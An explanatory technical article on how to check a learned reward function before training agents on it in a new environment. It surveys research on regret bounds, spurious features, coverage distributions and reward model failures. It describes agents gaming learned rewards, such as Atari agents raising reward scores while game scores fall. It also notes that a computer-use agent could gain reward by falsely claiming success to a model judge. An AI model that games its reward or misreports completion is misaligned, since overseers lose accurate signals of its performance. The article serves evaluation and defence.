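# Checking a learned reward before using it in a new environment

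## What a learned reward is and what the check must establish

A learned reward is a function that scores what an agent does, which engineers fit to human demonstrations or judgements instead of writing by hand. They need one for goals that, unlike winning a board game, nobody can put into a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. Even a robot that pushes a peg into a hole usually needs one if it is guided only by camera pixels. The engineers then train an agent to score as highly as it can. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. Because the goal is in a separate function, people can examine it before any agent pursues it.

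That check matters most when the agent will work in a new environment. A reward fitted to data from one setting can score behaviour correctly there but wrongly elsewhere, and an agent trained on it elsewhere will learn behaviour that the reward wrongly scores highly.

### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, and the state, the action and the next state form one *transition*. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "on below 70°F, off otherwise". A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability.

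Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, a chain of transitions. Its *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$g(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

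The room's starting temperature and its physics belong to the *environment*. Both may change if the thermostat is moved to a draughty house, but the goal of 70°F stays the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats a new environment as one with the same possible states and actions, but where the agent may start in a different state or its actions may have different effects. A correct reward is still correct there, but a policy may stop working, since the heater might have to come on at 71°F in the draughty house.

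Language models fit the same scheme, with most of the machinery removed.

| | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | room temperature | prompt |
| Action | heater on or off | a whole response |
| What happens next | the room warms or cools | nothing: the next prompt comes from a dataset |
| Reward | one per step | one score for the whole response |
| Discounting | γ below 1 | usually none |

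An episode is one step long, so the return is simply the score. The policy is the model's probability distribution over responses. Training does not start from nothing, as it does for the thermostat, but from a model that already writes well, and developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from it. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref. A larger β holds it closer. For a language model, a new environment means unfamiliar prompts. New responses matter as much, because training changes what the model writes even when the prompts stay the same.

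### Learning a reward from people

Demonstrations are one source of evidence about a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice, but many rewards fit this description. Someone who switches the heater on below 70°F and off above it might have a reward that gives 1 point for every comfortable minute, or one that subtracts a point for every degree away from 70°F. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over the possible rewards, while maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses an entropy criterion to choose one.

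The other main source is pairwise comparison: people see two responses to a prompt, or two trajectories of a robot, and pick the better one. Developers usually fit a *reward model*, a neural network that outputs a score, with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

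Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives for the chosen response.

Only the difference between the two scores appears in the formula. Add any amount f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, and it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a proof that two rewards related in this way imply the same preferences and also the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. So the free constant does no harm in training. (In tasks with many steps, potential shaping is a wider family of harmless changes.)

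The constant matters to anyone checking the reward. A reward model may give an answer about cooking a 4 and an answer about tax law a 1 even if the cooking answer is no better. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends the point to whole domains. If the training data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, they do not determine how a poem's score relates to a program's. If average scores fall in a new domain, a tester therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the responses are worse, the reward has become inaccurate or the constant has shifted.

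Real comparisons also may not follow the formula. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting then finds the closest preferences that scores can express, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the data and weighted by how often each pair occurs. Even when people's preferences follow the formula exactly, fitting is guaranteed to recover them only for the pairs compared in the data. For other pairs, the scores depend on how the network happened to generalize. This is how *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives later, affects a reward that passed every test in its original environment.

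### Regret

How bad is a wrong reward? The natural measure is what it costs. Let R be the true reward, π\* the best policy under R, and π̂ the policy that somebody obtains by optimizing the learned reward. The *regret* is the true return that π̂ gives up:

$$\text{regret} = G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat{\pi})$$

where G_R is expected return under the true reward. The learned reward appears here only through the policy it leads to. Its scores may be wrong almost everywhere and still cost nothing, if the errors never change which policy comes out on top.

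Regret also depends on both the reward and the environment. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case, an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same expected return, so even a completely wrong reward has zero regret.

If the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, any policy's learned and true returns differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This is a special case of a result that Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination*. The regret from choosing a policy by the learned reward is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

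ε is hard to measure because it is the largest error over all states and actions, and a test on a sample gives only the errors on that sample. The bound is also loose. Timor and colleagues tested their full version, which also allows for errors in a learned model of the environment, on 525 simulated configurations. It always held, but in the median case it overstated the real gap by a factor of about 65.

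### Training a policy to see what happens

People usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues call this the *rollout method*. It is appealing because people ultimately care about behaviour, and because the true reward is seldom available for direct comparison. But the method has two opposite faults.

Testing a learned reward by training an agent on it can make a good reward look bad. Reinforcement learning often fails for other reasons, such as too little exploration or a badly chosen setting, and the agent then behaves poorly even though the reward is sound. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a failed rollout often leaves it unclear whether the reward or the training was at fault. For language models, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement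 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the result may depend on the training algorithm, the network and the amount of computation, and that nobody knows which of these choices matter most.

The more dangerous fault is that it can pass a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C. The learned reward also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. In training the agent goes to A, so every rollout looks perfect. In a new environment where A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

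If the user values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, regret is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, the largest it could be there. The learned reward is the same in both. A person who compared B with C once and then looked up their scores would have found the mistake without training anything.

The same thing can happen even when everything stays reachable. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a three-by-three grid, one of which includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. When every move goes where the agent intends, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so rollouts don't show the difference. Once the agent may slip, the best policy under the cliff reward takes a detour along the top row and incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from the cliff.

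Their maze experiment provides a less artificial example. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward together. The policies trained with these rewards did well, with average true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, compared with −5.19 for a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards in the same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues take this to mean that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made but failed on those a new policy made. Anyone who judged the rewards by the original policies would have approved both.

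Using people as judges has a further weakness. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so whatever fooled the people who supplied the training data can also fool the evaluators.

### Noise and the wrong feature

Learned rewards can fail in two ways. On inputs unlike its training data, a reward may be *noisy*, with scores that scatter randomly around the true values. Or it may *track the wrong feature*, one that correlated with good behaviour in the training data but doesn't elsewhere. Its scores are then confident but systematically wrong.

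Timor and colleagues work out what each does to training by policy gradients, in which the agent repeatedly nudges its policy in the direction that seems to raise the return. Suppose each observed reward is the true one plus fresh random noise with mean zero. The estimated direction is then still right on average, and the extra variance from the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of trajectories. Now suppose the reward contains a systematic error b(s, a). The average estimate becomes

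$$\nabla J + \nabla B$$

where J is the true expected return and B is the expected discounted sum of the errors. The agent climbs both at once, and no number of extra trajectories removes the second term.

Noise can do more harm than this suggests, though. The reassuring result requires a fresh draw of the noise each time, but a finished reward model is a fixed function that returns the same wrong score whenever the same input comes up. Strictly, all its errors are of the b(s, a) kind. Scattered errors may largely cancel while a policy visits many different situations, but optimizing for high scores will tend to lead the policy to inputs where the error is upward.

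In practice, scattered errors and wrong features differ in how a tester can find them. Scattered errors depend largely on chance during training, so a second model trained on the same data will probably make different ones. Ensembles are based on this idea. A wrong feature comes from the data, so every model fitted to those data is liable to learn it.

When a reward learned for a language model depends on the wrong feature, that feature is often stylistic. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if many of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may give detail and politeness more weight on all prompts, even those where they are irrelevant.

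In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scores each attempt from camera images and the written instruction. Before any training on that reward, successful attempts scored 0.64 on average and attempts that opened the upper drawer instead scored 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, so its scores reflected whether the robot opened a drawer but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

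Training with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's record of task completion as the reward raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Measuring only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer.

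### What "before optimization" allows

Michaud, Gleave and Russell want to know whether a learned reward fails to reflect human preferences before training a policy, "and certainly before deploying" one. Such a check excludes only training a policy on the learned reward in the new environment. The tester may score stored data with the reward, run existing policies in the new environment, and ask people to label or rank the results. The existing policies can include random ones, the agent's starting policy and policies trained earlier for something else.

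Luo and colleagues' check for the drawer robot stays within these limits. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure, and score all the attempts with the reward. For the drawer task, they flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher than the average attempt. In their studies, the check took between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand. A single training run took 5,040.

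In one borderline case, a tester draws many responses from an existing language model and reads the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but picking the maximum is already a weak form of optimization. It seems fair to allow it, since the policy does not change and the tester learns, with little compute, which kinds of responses the reward scores highly.

Some checks need only unlabelled inputs from the new environment. Others need several trained reward models, people's time, or a *reference reward*, meaning the true reward or a trusted stand-in for it. No check can examine the behaviour of the policy that training will produce, because that policy does not exist yet. The reward must therefore correctly rank all the outcomes the future agent could reach, including those that no existing policy reaches more than once in a thousand attempts, so good average accuracy on current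 behaviour is not enough.

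## How learned rewards have failed outside their training conditions

### A frozen reward in Atari games

An early and much-cited failure comes from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Each agent started from an expert's demonstrations, then trained on the output of a reward model, which learned from an annotator's comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. The agent and the reward model trained together, and the annotator compared new clips as the agent's play changed, making up to 6,800 comparisons in all. In most runs the annotator was a program that picked the clip with the better game score, so its choices contained no human error.

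The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward should make learning easier, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's score for the new agent's play kept rising while the game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues reprint the plot of these scores as their example of an agent gaming its reward. The plot shows only one run per game, so we can't use it to estimate how often such a collapse happens.

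An accuracy test probably would not have caught the loophole if the test clips came from the original agent. Ibarz and colleagues also plotted learned reward against game score for the play of successfully trained agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the two agreed well when the program had supplied the comparisons, so the loophole must have been in play that those agents rarely produced. A tester would have needed clips from other players, such as random or half-trained agents, and even those might not have shown it.

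While the reward was still being trained, the annotator's ratings closed its loopholes. As soon as the agent began to exploit one, the annotator saw clips of the new behaviour and marked them down, which corrected the reward. A finished reward carried into a new environment is frozen, so it no longer receives these corrections.

Leike and colleagues add that an agent can't feed the reward model an arbitrary image, because it can only produce images through its actions in the environment. A loophole that the agent couldn't exploit in one environment may therefore be easy to exploit in another.

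### When a second agent fails

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made this kind of retraining the main experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the first agent trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

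More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. A tester who chose the reward whose original agent performed best would therefore have picked from the group of rewards that produced the worst new agents.

The researchers' hypothesis is that a skilled agent supplies narrow data. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips show good running, and few show the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out flailing, and the reward was trained on hardly any data of that kind. With 1 million steps, the clips cover the whole range more evenly. The effect did not clearly appear in the group's gridworld experiments, but a tester can still check whether the comparisons include the clumsy behaviour that every new agent begins with.

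A second experiment shows the problem more directly, using a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. The neural network still assigns rewards to the outer squares, and sometimes one is higher than the reward for any inner square. When this happens, an agent that fully optimizes the learned reward will leave the inner room to collect it. McKinney and colleagues call these spurious high rewards "reward delusions".

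With a single network as the reward, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. To see why, suppose all five networks correctly give a square in the inner room a reward of 1, but give a square outside 1.5, 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. With the first network alone, the agent would go outside, but the average is 0.4, so it stays. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 45% of a single network's (a factor of √5) if their errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce an error that all five share.

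The ensemble barely changed how well the first agents did, so watching them would not have revealed the difference. In a small grid, it is easier to score every square and check whether the maximum falls where there are no data. This takes no labels, but a camera-guided robot has too many states to list. The adversarially learned maze rewards of Gleave and colleagues also failed when agents were retrained on them, and are another case of judging a reward by the wrong agent.

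### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that learned rewards failed in three simulated robot tasks even with ample data. They trained on 52,326 comparisons, all labelled without error by the true reward, and gave the network every input it needed to work out that reward.

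| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad policy an average return of 45.0 and the good policy 3.4. The reinforcement learning therefore did not cause the failure, since the agent had found behavior that the reward scored highly.

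In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The network used the signed distance, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head. Accuracy on unseen comparisons looked fine because few if any comparisons showed a spoon there. One extra comparison, between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head, would have exposed the mistake.

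In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. That weight hardly matters at ordinary speeds, but a spinning arm moves so much faster than the arm in the training data that the speed term outweighs everything else. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Removal did not help in the feeding task because the network was misusing an input that does matter.

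Noisy labels made policies much worse while the learned reward's test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated annotators who chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, gave less weight to early moments, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, or mislabeled one pair in ten. With the probabilistic annotator and the one who skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. One reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

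The researchers also used EPIC, a distance between reward functions, to measure how far each learned reward was from the true one. On the transitions used to learn the reward, the rewards from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those from clean labels, but they were further from it on the transitions that agents visited in training. A tester who measured only on the data used to learn the reward would therefore have ranked the rewards in the wrong order.

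The largest drop in success, from 97.3% to 4.0%, came when the reward model for the feeding task no longer received information about the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also lacked this information succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore act without the information, but the reward model needed it to judge the behaviour. A tester could catch this problem without running the model, because its list of inputs shows that it must give a full spoon and an empty one the same score.

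Chance can decide which feature a reward model learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small gridworld tasks with planted cues. In one, the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. In another, it has to cross a row of lava to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which stops rippling whenever the agent stands still, whether or not it is at the goal. On the lava task, the standard method had a mean return of 8.7 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs rewarded the real goal and others rewarded the planted cue. Not every model learns a wrong feature in the data, so training a second model will sometimes reveal it.

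### Robot rewards that score video

All of these experiments used small tasks and small networks. Robot developers now often use large vision-language models that score a video against a written instruction. These models are trained on far more data but make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding an object above the towel it was meant to go on. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully pulled a drawer open. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction made such models give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory.

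The drawer robot from the previous section shows how a good overall figure can hide a mistake of this kind. Luo and colleagues measured how often a random success scores higher than a random failure, a statistic called AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. For Robometer it was 0.850, which looks respectable. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539. Only about 17% of the starting policy's failures were of that type, and the others were easy to recognize:

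$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Training in simulation on Robometer's scores then made the rare failure more common, and the effect carried over to a physical robot arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training and 24.2% after. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of task completion, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials after training.

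In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube beside it. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, training on this reward raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training on the same reward lowered the rate from 18% to zero. Someone who tested only the second arrangement would have concluded that the reward worked very well.

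### Rewards computed on imagined futures

Trying actions on a real robot is slow, so some developers have a *world model* generate a video of what would happen and a reward model score it. The score can be wrong because the reward model misjudges the video or because the video shows something that would not happen.

In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 384 starting situations, each with five short action sequences, one of which was an existing training example for the robot. They ran all five in a simulator to measure their actual quality, then had the reward model pick the best one from imagined videos. The model replaced the existing example 310 times, and 219 of those replacements were worse. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the good replacements gained more in total than the bad ones lost.

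A reward model that saw only the first image and the planned actions picked the best of five candidates 30.0% of the time. A model that scored imagined videos did so 33.1% of the time, and one that scored recordings of the real execution did so 50.5% of the time. Imagined video therefore improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points over no video, and real video by about 20. Even a perfect world model would have left the reward model missing the best candidate about half the time, as it did with real recordings.

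The group also trained an auditor, a second model that estimates whether a high score is a serious overestimate. Of the 310 replacements, 23 were serious overestimates. The rate was 22.6% in the fifth of replacements with the highest estimated risk and 1.6% in the fifth with the lowest. When Kong and colleagues used the auditor to reject replacements and also required a clear lead in the score, 111 replacements remained. The share that were worse than the original fell from 71% to 53% (59 of 111), and policies trained on the resulting examples succeeded more often. The auditor also has to learn from real outcomes. Training and testing it and the reward model took 32,000 executions paired with imagined videos, although imagined videos are meant to reduce the need for real executions.

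### Judging software and computer use

Rewards for generated software can also depend on the behaviour of the agent that tries out the software. Someone reading the code may not notice that a game freezes when the player presses a key, so Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, had an agent try out each application and gave a reward model the recording. They tested the reward on 6,858 pairs of web applications, where people had chosen one from each pair. They collected the recordings in three ways: clicking at random, planning all the actions in advance, or choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The table gives the percentage agreement with people for reward models that saw no source code.

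| Recordings used to train the reward | Tested on random clicking | Tested on advance planning | Tested on step-by-step use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | 67.95 | 68.05 | 68.85 |
| Advance planning | 67.72 | 69.03 | 68.67 |
| Step-by-step use | 67.29 | 68.39 | 70.07 |

The accuracy of the model trained on step-by-step recordings falls from 70.07% to 67.29% when the recordings come from random clicking, even though the applications and the human choices are essentially the same. Guessing would give 50%, so the model loses about a seventh of its advantage over chance.

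Most of this loss seems to come from poorer evidence rather than the mismatch with training. Even the model trained on random clicking reaches only 67.95% on random clicking, and it improves to 68.85% when it receives better recordings. The remaining 0.66 points could come from the mismatch or from chance, since Chi and colleagues tested one model per row and call the comparison exploratory. Another of their experiments is more reliable because it repeats the training with five to ten random seeds. In that experiment, replacing the recording agent with a weaker one lowered scores by 2.7 to 3.1 points at all three model sizes, so a larger reward model did not help.

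A reward model for agents that operate a computer has to decide whether the agent completed its task, and the agent's own account can mislead it. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 27 vision-language models with human verdicts on 1,019 recorded attempts on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. The models usually erred by accepting a failed run in which the agent claimed success, because they relied more on what the agent wrote than on what the screen showed. On the hardest cases, they were right 52% of the time on average. An agent trained on such a reward could get more reward by claiming success convincingly. A tester can test for this weakness on failed runs that end with a confident claim of success.

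Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, avoid the agent's account by giving the evaluator only the instruction and the final screenshot. It still makes mistakes, and its error rates differ between macOS, Windows and Linux, so a rate measured on one system can't be carried over to another. They measure the share of failures it accepts, e₋, and the share of successes it rejects, e₊, and replace its verdict r̃ (1 or 0) by

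$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

If the learned reward accepts 20% of failed attempts (e₋) and rejects 10% of successful ones (e₊), the corrected reward is 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.29 for a rejection, which averages 0 over failures and 1 over successes. Agents trained on the corrected rewards did better than agents trained on the raw ones. But the averages are right only if every failed attempt is equally likely to be accepted. If some kinds of failure are accepted more often, training will favour those. The correction doesn't prevent this, because on any one system it never changes which of two screenshots gets the higher reward.

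New languages look like a milder problem, at least for the strongest models. *mR3* (2025) notes that reward models still do worse in languages other than English, but *Lost in Translation* (2026) finds that GPT-5 judges almost as accurately in Kazakh (80.6%) as in English (81.7%).

### Three recurring patterns

Many of these rewards tracked the wrong feature, often called a *spurious feature*. Examples include the signed distance to the mouth, the position of a cube, and an agent's claim to have finished. Training on more data of the same kind won't fix the problem, and testing on such data won't reveal it, because the feature predicts success in that data. The tester needs cases in which the feature no longer predicts success, and to find them has to think of the feature first or discover it in failed attempts.

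Others had *unconstrained values*, meaning that the network's output was arbitrary in some region the data did not cover. The outer room of the gridworld is the clearest example. A tester can check for this problem by finding where the data are thin and whether high scores occur there, without guessing what the reward wrongly counts as success. Chi and colleagues anticipated a problem of this sort. Their reward model had not been trained on any websites that failed to build, so before using it to train an agent they set fixed penalties by hand, from −3.5 for a site that did not display to −5 for submitting nothing.

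The third pattern is a *changed observation*. The behaviour may be as good or bad as before, but the reward model receives a different or less informative input, such as an imagined video, another agent's recording or a reworded instruction. Sometimes the input left out too much from the start, as with the hidden food. A tester can detect the effect of a changed observation by scoring the same behaviour with both inputs and comparing the results.

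One failure can fit more than one pattern. The spinning arm's failure began with a spurious feature, the small weight on joint speed, but the harm occurred at speeds missing from the training data. Someone who varied the speed only within the range of that data would have seen a slight effect and probably ignored it.

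## Choosing the situations to test

The errors a check can find depend on its *coverage distribution*, the mix of transitions (or of prompts and responses) on which the tester scores the reward. To build one, the tester lists how the new environment will differ and then finds policies whose behaviour covers those differences.

### What can change

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction into five parts, any of which may differ between training and use, or change during use.

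| Part | Example for a robot | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | objects start in other places | prompts come from other users |
| Observations | the camera has moved | the reward model sees a shortened conversation |
| Policy implementation | new hardware carries out commands less precisely | a compressed version of the model runs |
| Dynamics | the floor is slippery | a website responds differently to a click |
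| Reward | the owner wants something else | users want shorter answers |

A change of the kind in the last row makes a learned reward wrong even if it was perfect before, and the tester can detect this only with labels from the new users. In the other rows the goal stays the same, and the tester checks whether the learned reward still measures it correctly.

A change in observations can be hard to notice. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. "Left" still appears 70% of the time, so a tester who compares old and new images sees no difference. A learned reward that gives 1 point whenever the image shows the agent on the left would average 0.7 in both settings, but in the second it would be wrong every time. The tester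 can catch this by putting the agent in a known position and looking at the image.

A reward model that stays accurate under one kind of change may fail under another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on mathematics. The first prompts a language model to judge whether a response is good, and the second computes the score from the probability that the language model gives the response. On data like the training data, they were 97.9% and 97.2% accurate. When the wording changed, the first was 91.8% accurate and the second 51.5%. When the subject changed, both were close to guessing (56.3% and 51.7%).

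Real changes also involve several differences at once. According to *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), human preference datasets about the same quality, whether helpfulness or harmlessness, still differ in prompt length, response length, and what annotators looked for. If a reward model does worse on a new dataset, the drop alone doesn't show which difference caused it. To find out, a tester has to change one thing at a time.

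The taxonomy has no entry for new actions, such as those a robot gains with a different gripper or a software agent gains with a new tool. No old policy uses these actions, so the tester has to add them to the test. Wibowo and colleagues also leave out changes in behaviour that come from learning, because the environment has not changed. That makes sense for their purpose, but a tester of rewards must include these changes, since new behaviour alone misled the retrained Atari and maze agents.

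### Random, expert and mixed behaviour

A random policy tries many things but seldom gets far from the start, while an expert policy gets far but keeps to a narrow route. Gleave and colleagues compared the two in a simulated maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They also tried a mixture that switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step, so each stretch lasts about 20 steps on average.

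To test whether these choices could hide a bad reward, they built one called Mirage. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot, far from the start and across the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured how far each reward was from the true one with the EPIC distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that never affect the optimal policy. The table gives these distances multiplied by 1,000. The last column is the average true return of policies trained on each reward in a second maze, where the wall is in a different place.

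| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return in second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.04 |
| Adversarially learned, from states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −29.1 |

When measured on situations from expert behaviour, Mirage is as close to the true reward as the true reward is to itself (that distance is above zero only because of sampling error). On situations from random behaviour, Mirage still appears closer to the true reward than the reward fitted to labels does, even though the fitted reward trains good policies. Only the mixture of the two correctly places Mirage near the adversarially learned reward, which trains bad policies.

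The mixture works because the expert takes the agent round the wall and the random policy then leads it away from the goal. This example covers only one false peak in one maze, though. The mixture would still miss a false peak in a place that neither policy helps the agent reach.

Under random behaviour, the width of the confidence interval for Mirage's distance was a warning. The 95% interval ran from 3.5 to 35.2, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their means. Presumably a few chance visits to the mirage determined the estimate. A tester who sees an interval this wide should look for the transitions responsible and collect more data around them. Under expert behaviour, the interval for Mirage was about the same as the one for the true reward, so it gave no warning.

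How much data is enough? If a policy reaches some region in a fraction p of its attempts, the probability that n attempts all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If the policy reaches a region once in a thousand attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Even when the test includes a rare region, an average over all transitions may hide it, so the highest scores are worth checking as well as the average.

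More data from the same policy doesn't help if the policy never visits the region. A *black-box* test uses only the reward's outputs, so two rewards that agree on every tested transition get the same result, however much they differ elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues point out that this also applies to the rollout method.

Their bound on regret, which is proportional to a factor K, makes the requirement precise. K depends on two policies, the best one under the true reward and the best one under the learned reward. It is the largest ratio of how often either policy makes a transition at some time step to how often that transition occurs in the test. If one of them makes a transition 10% of the time and the test contains it 0.1% of the time, K is at least 100. If the test doesn't contain it, K is infinite and there is no guarantee.

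### Why not test everything?

Including every conceivable transition to avoid these gaps can weaken the test's guarantee. Consider a grid with 100 squares and four moves. There are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of square, move and next square, but if each move has only one result, just 400 can occur. A test spread evenly over all the combinations has a K of up to 40,000, while one spread evenly over the possible transitions has a K of at most 400, so the wider test's guarantee may be 100 times weaker.

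Impossible transitions can also make a good reward look bad. A learned reward has no training data on an agent that teleports, so its scores for teleporting are arbitrary. When Gleave and colleagues drew states and next states independently, the distance for the reward fitted to labels rose from 35.8 to 398, while the distance for the adversarially learned reward in the table fell slightly, from 572 to 541. The bad reward's distance had been 16 times the good one's and was now only 1.4 times as large. Mirage's distance was 0.06, so the extra transitions did not expose it either.

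A test that is too narrow can even reverse the ranking of two rewards. The researchers confined a random policy to a small square that didn't contain the goal. In this test, another adversarially learned reward was closer to the true reward than the reward fitted to labels was (a distance of 558 against 705), even though policies trained on the adversarial reward had a return of −29.0.

A transition counts as possible if it can happen in the new environment. If the new environment has a door where the old one had a wall, the test should include transitions through the door, even though they never occurred in the old environment.

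### Finding skilled and unskilled behaviour

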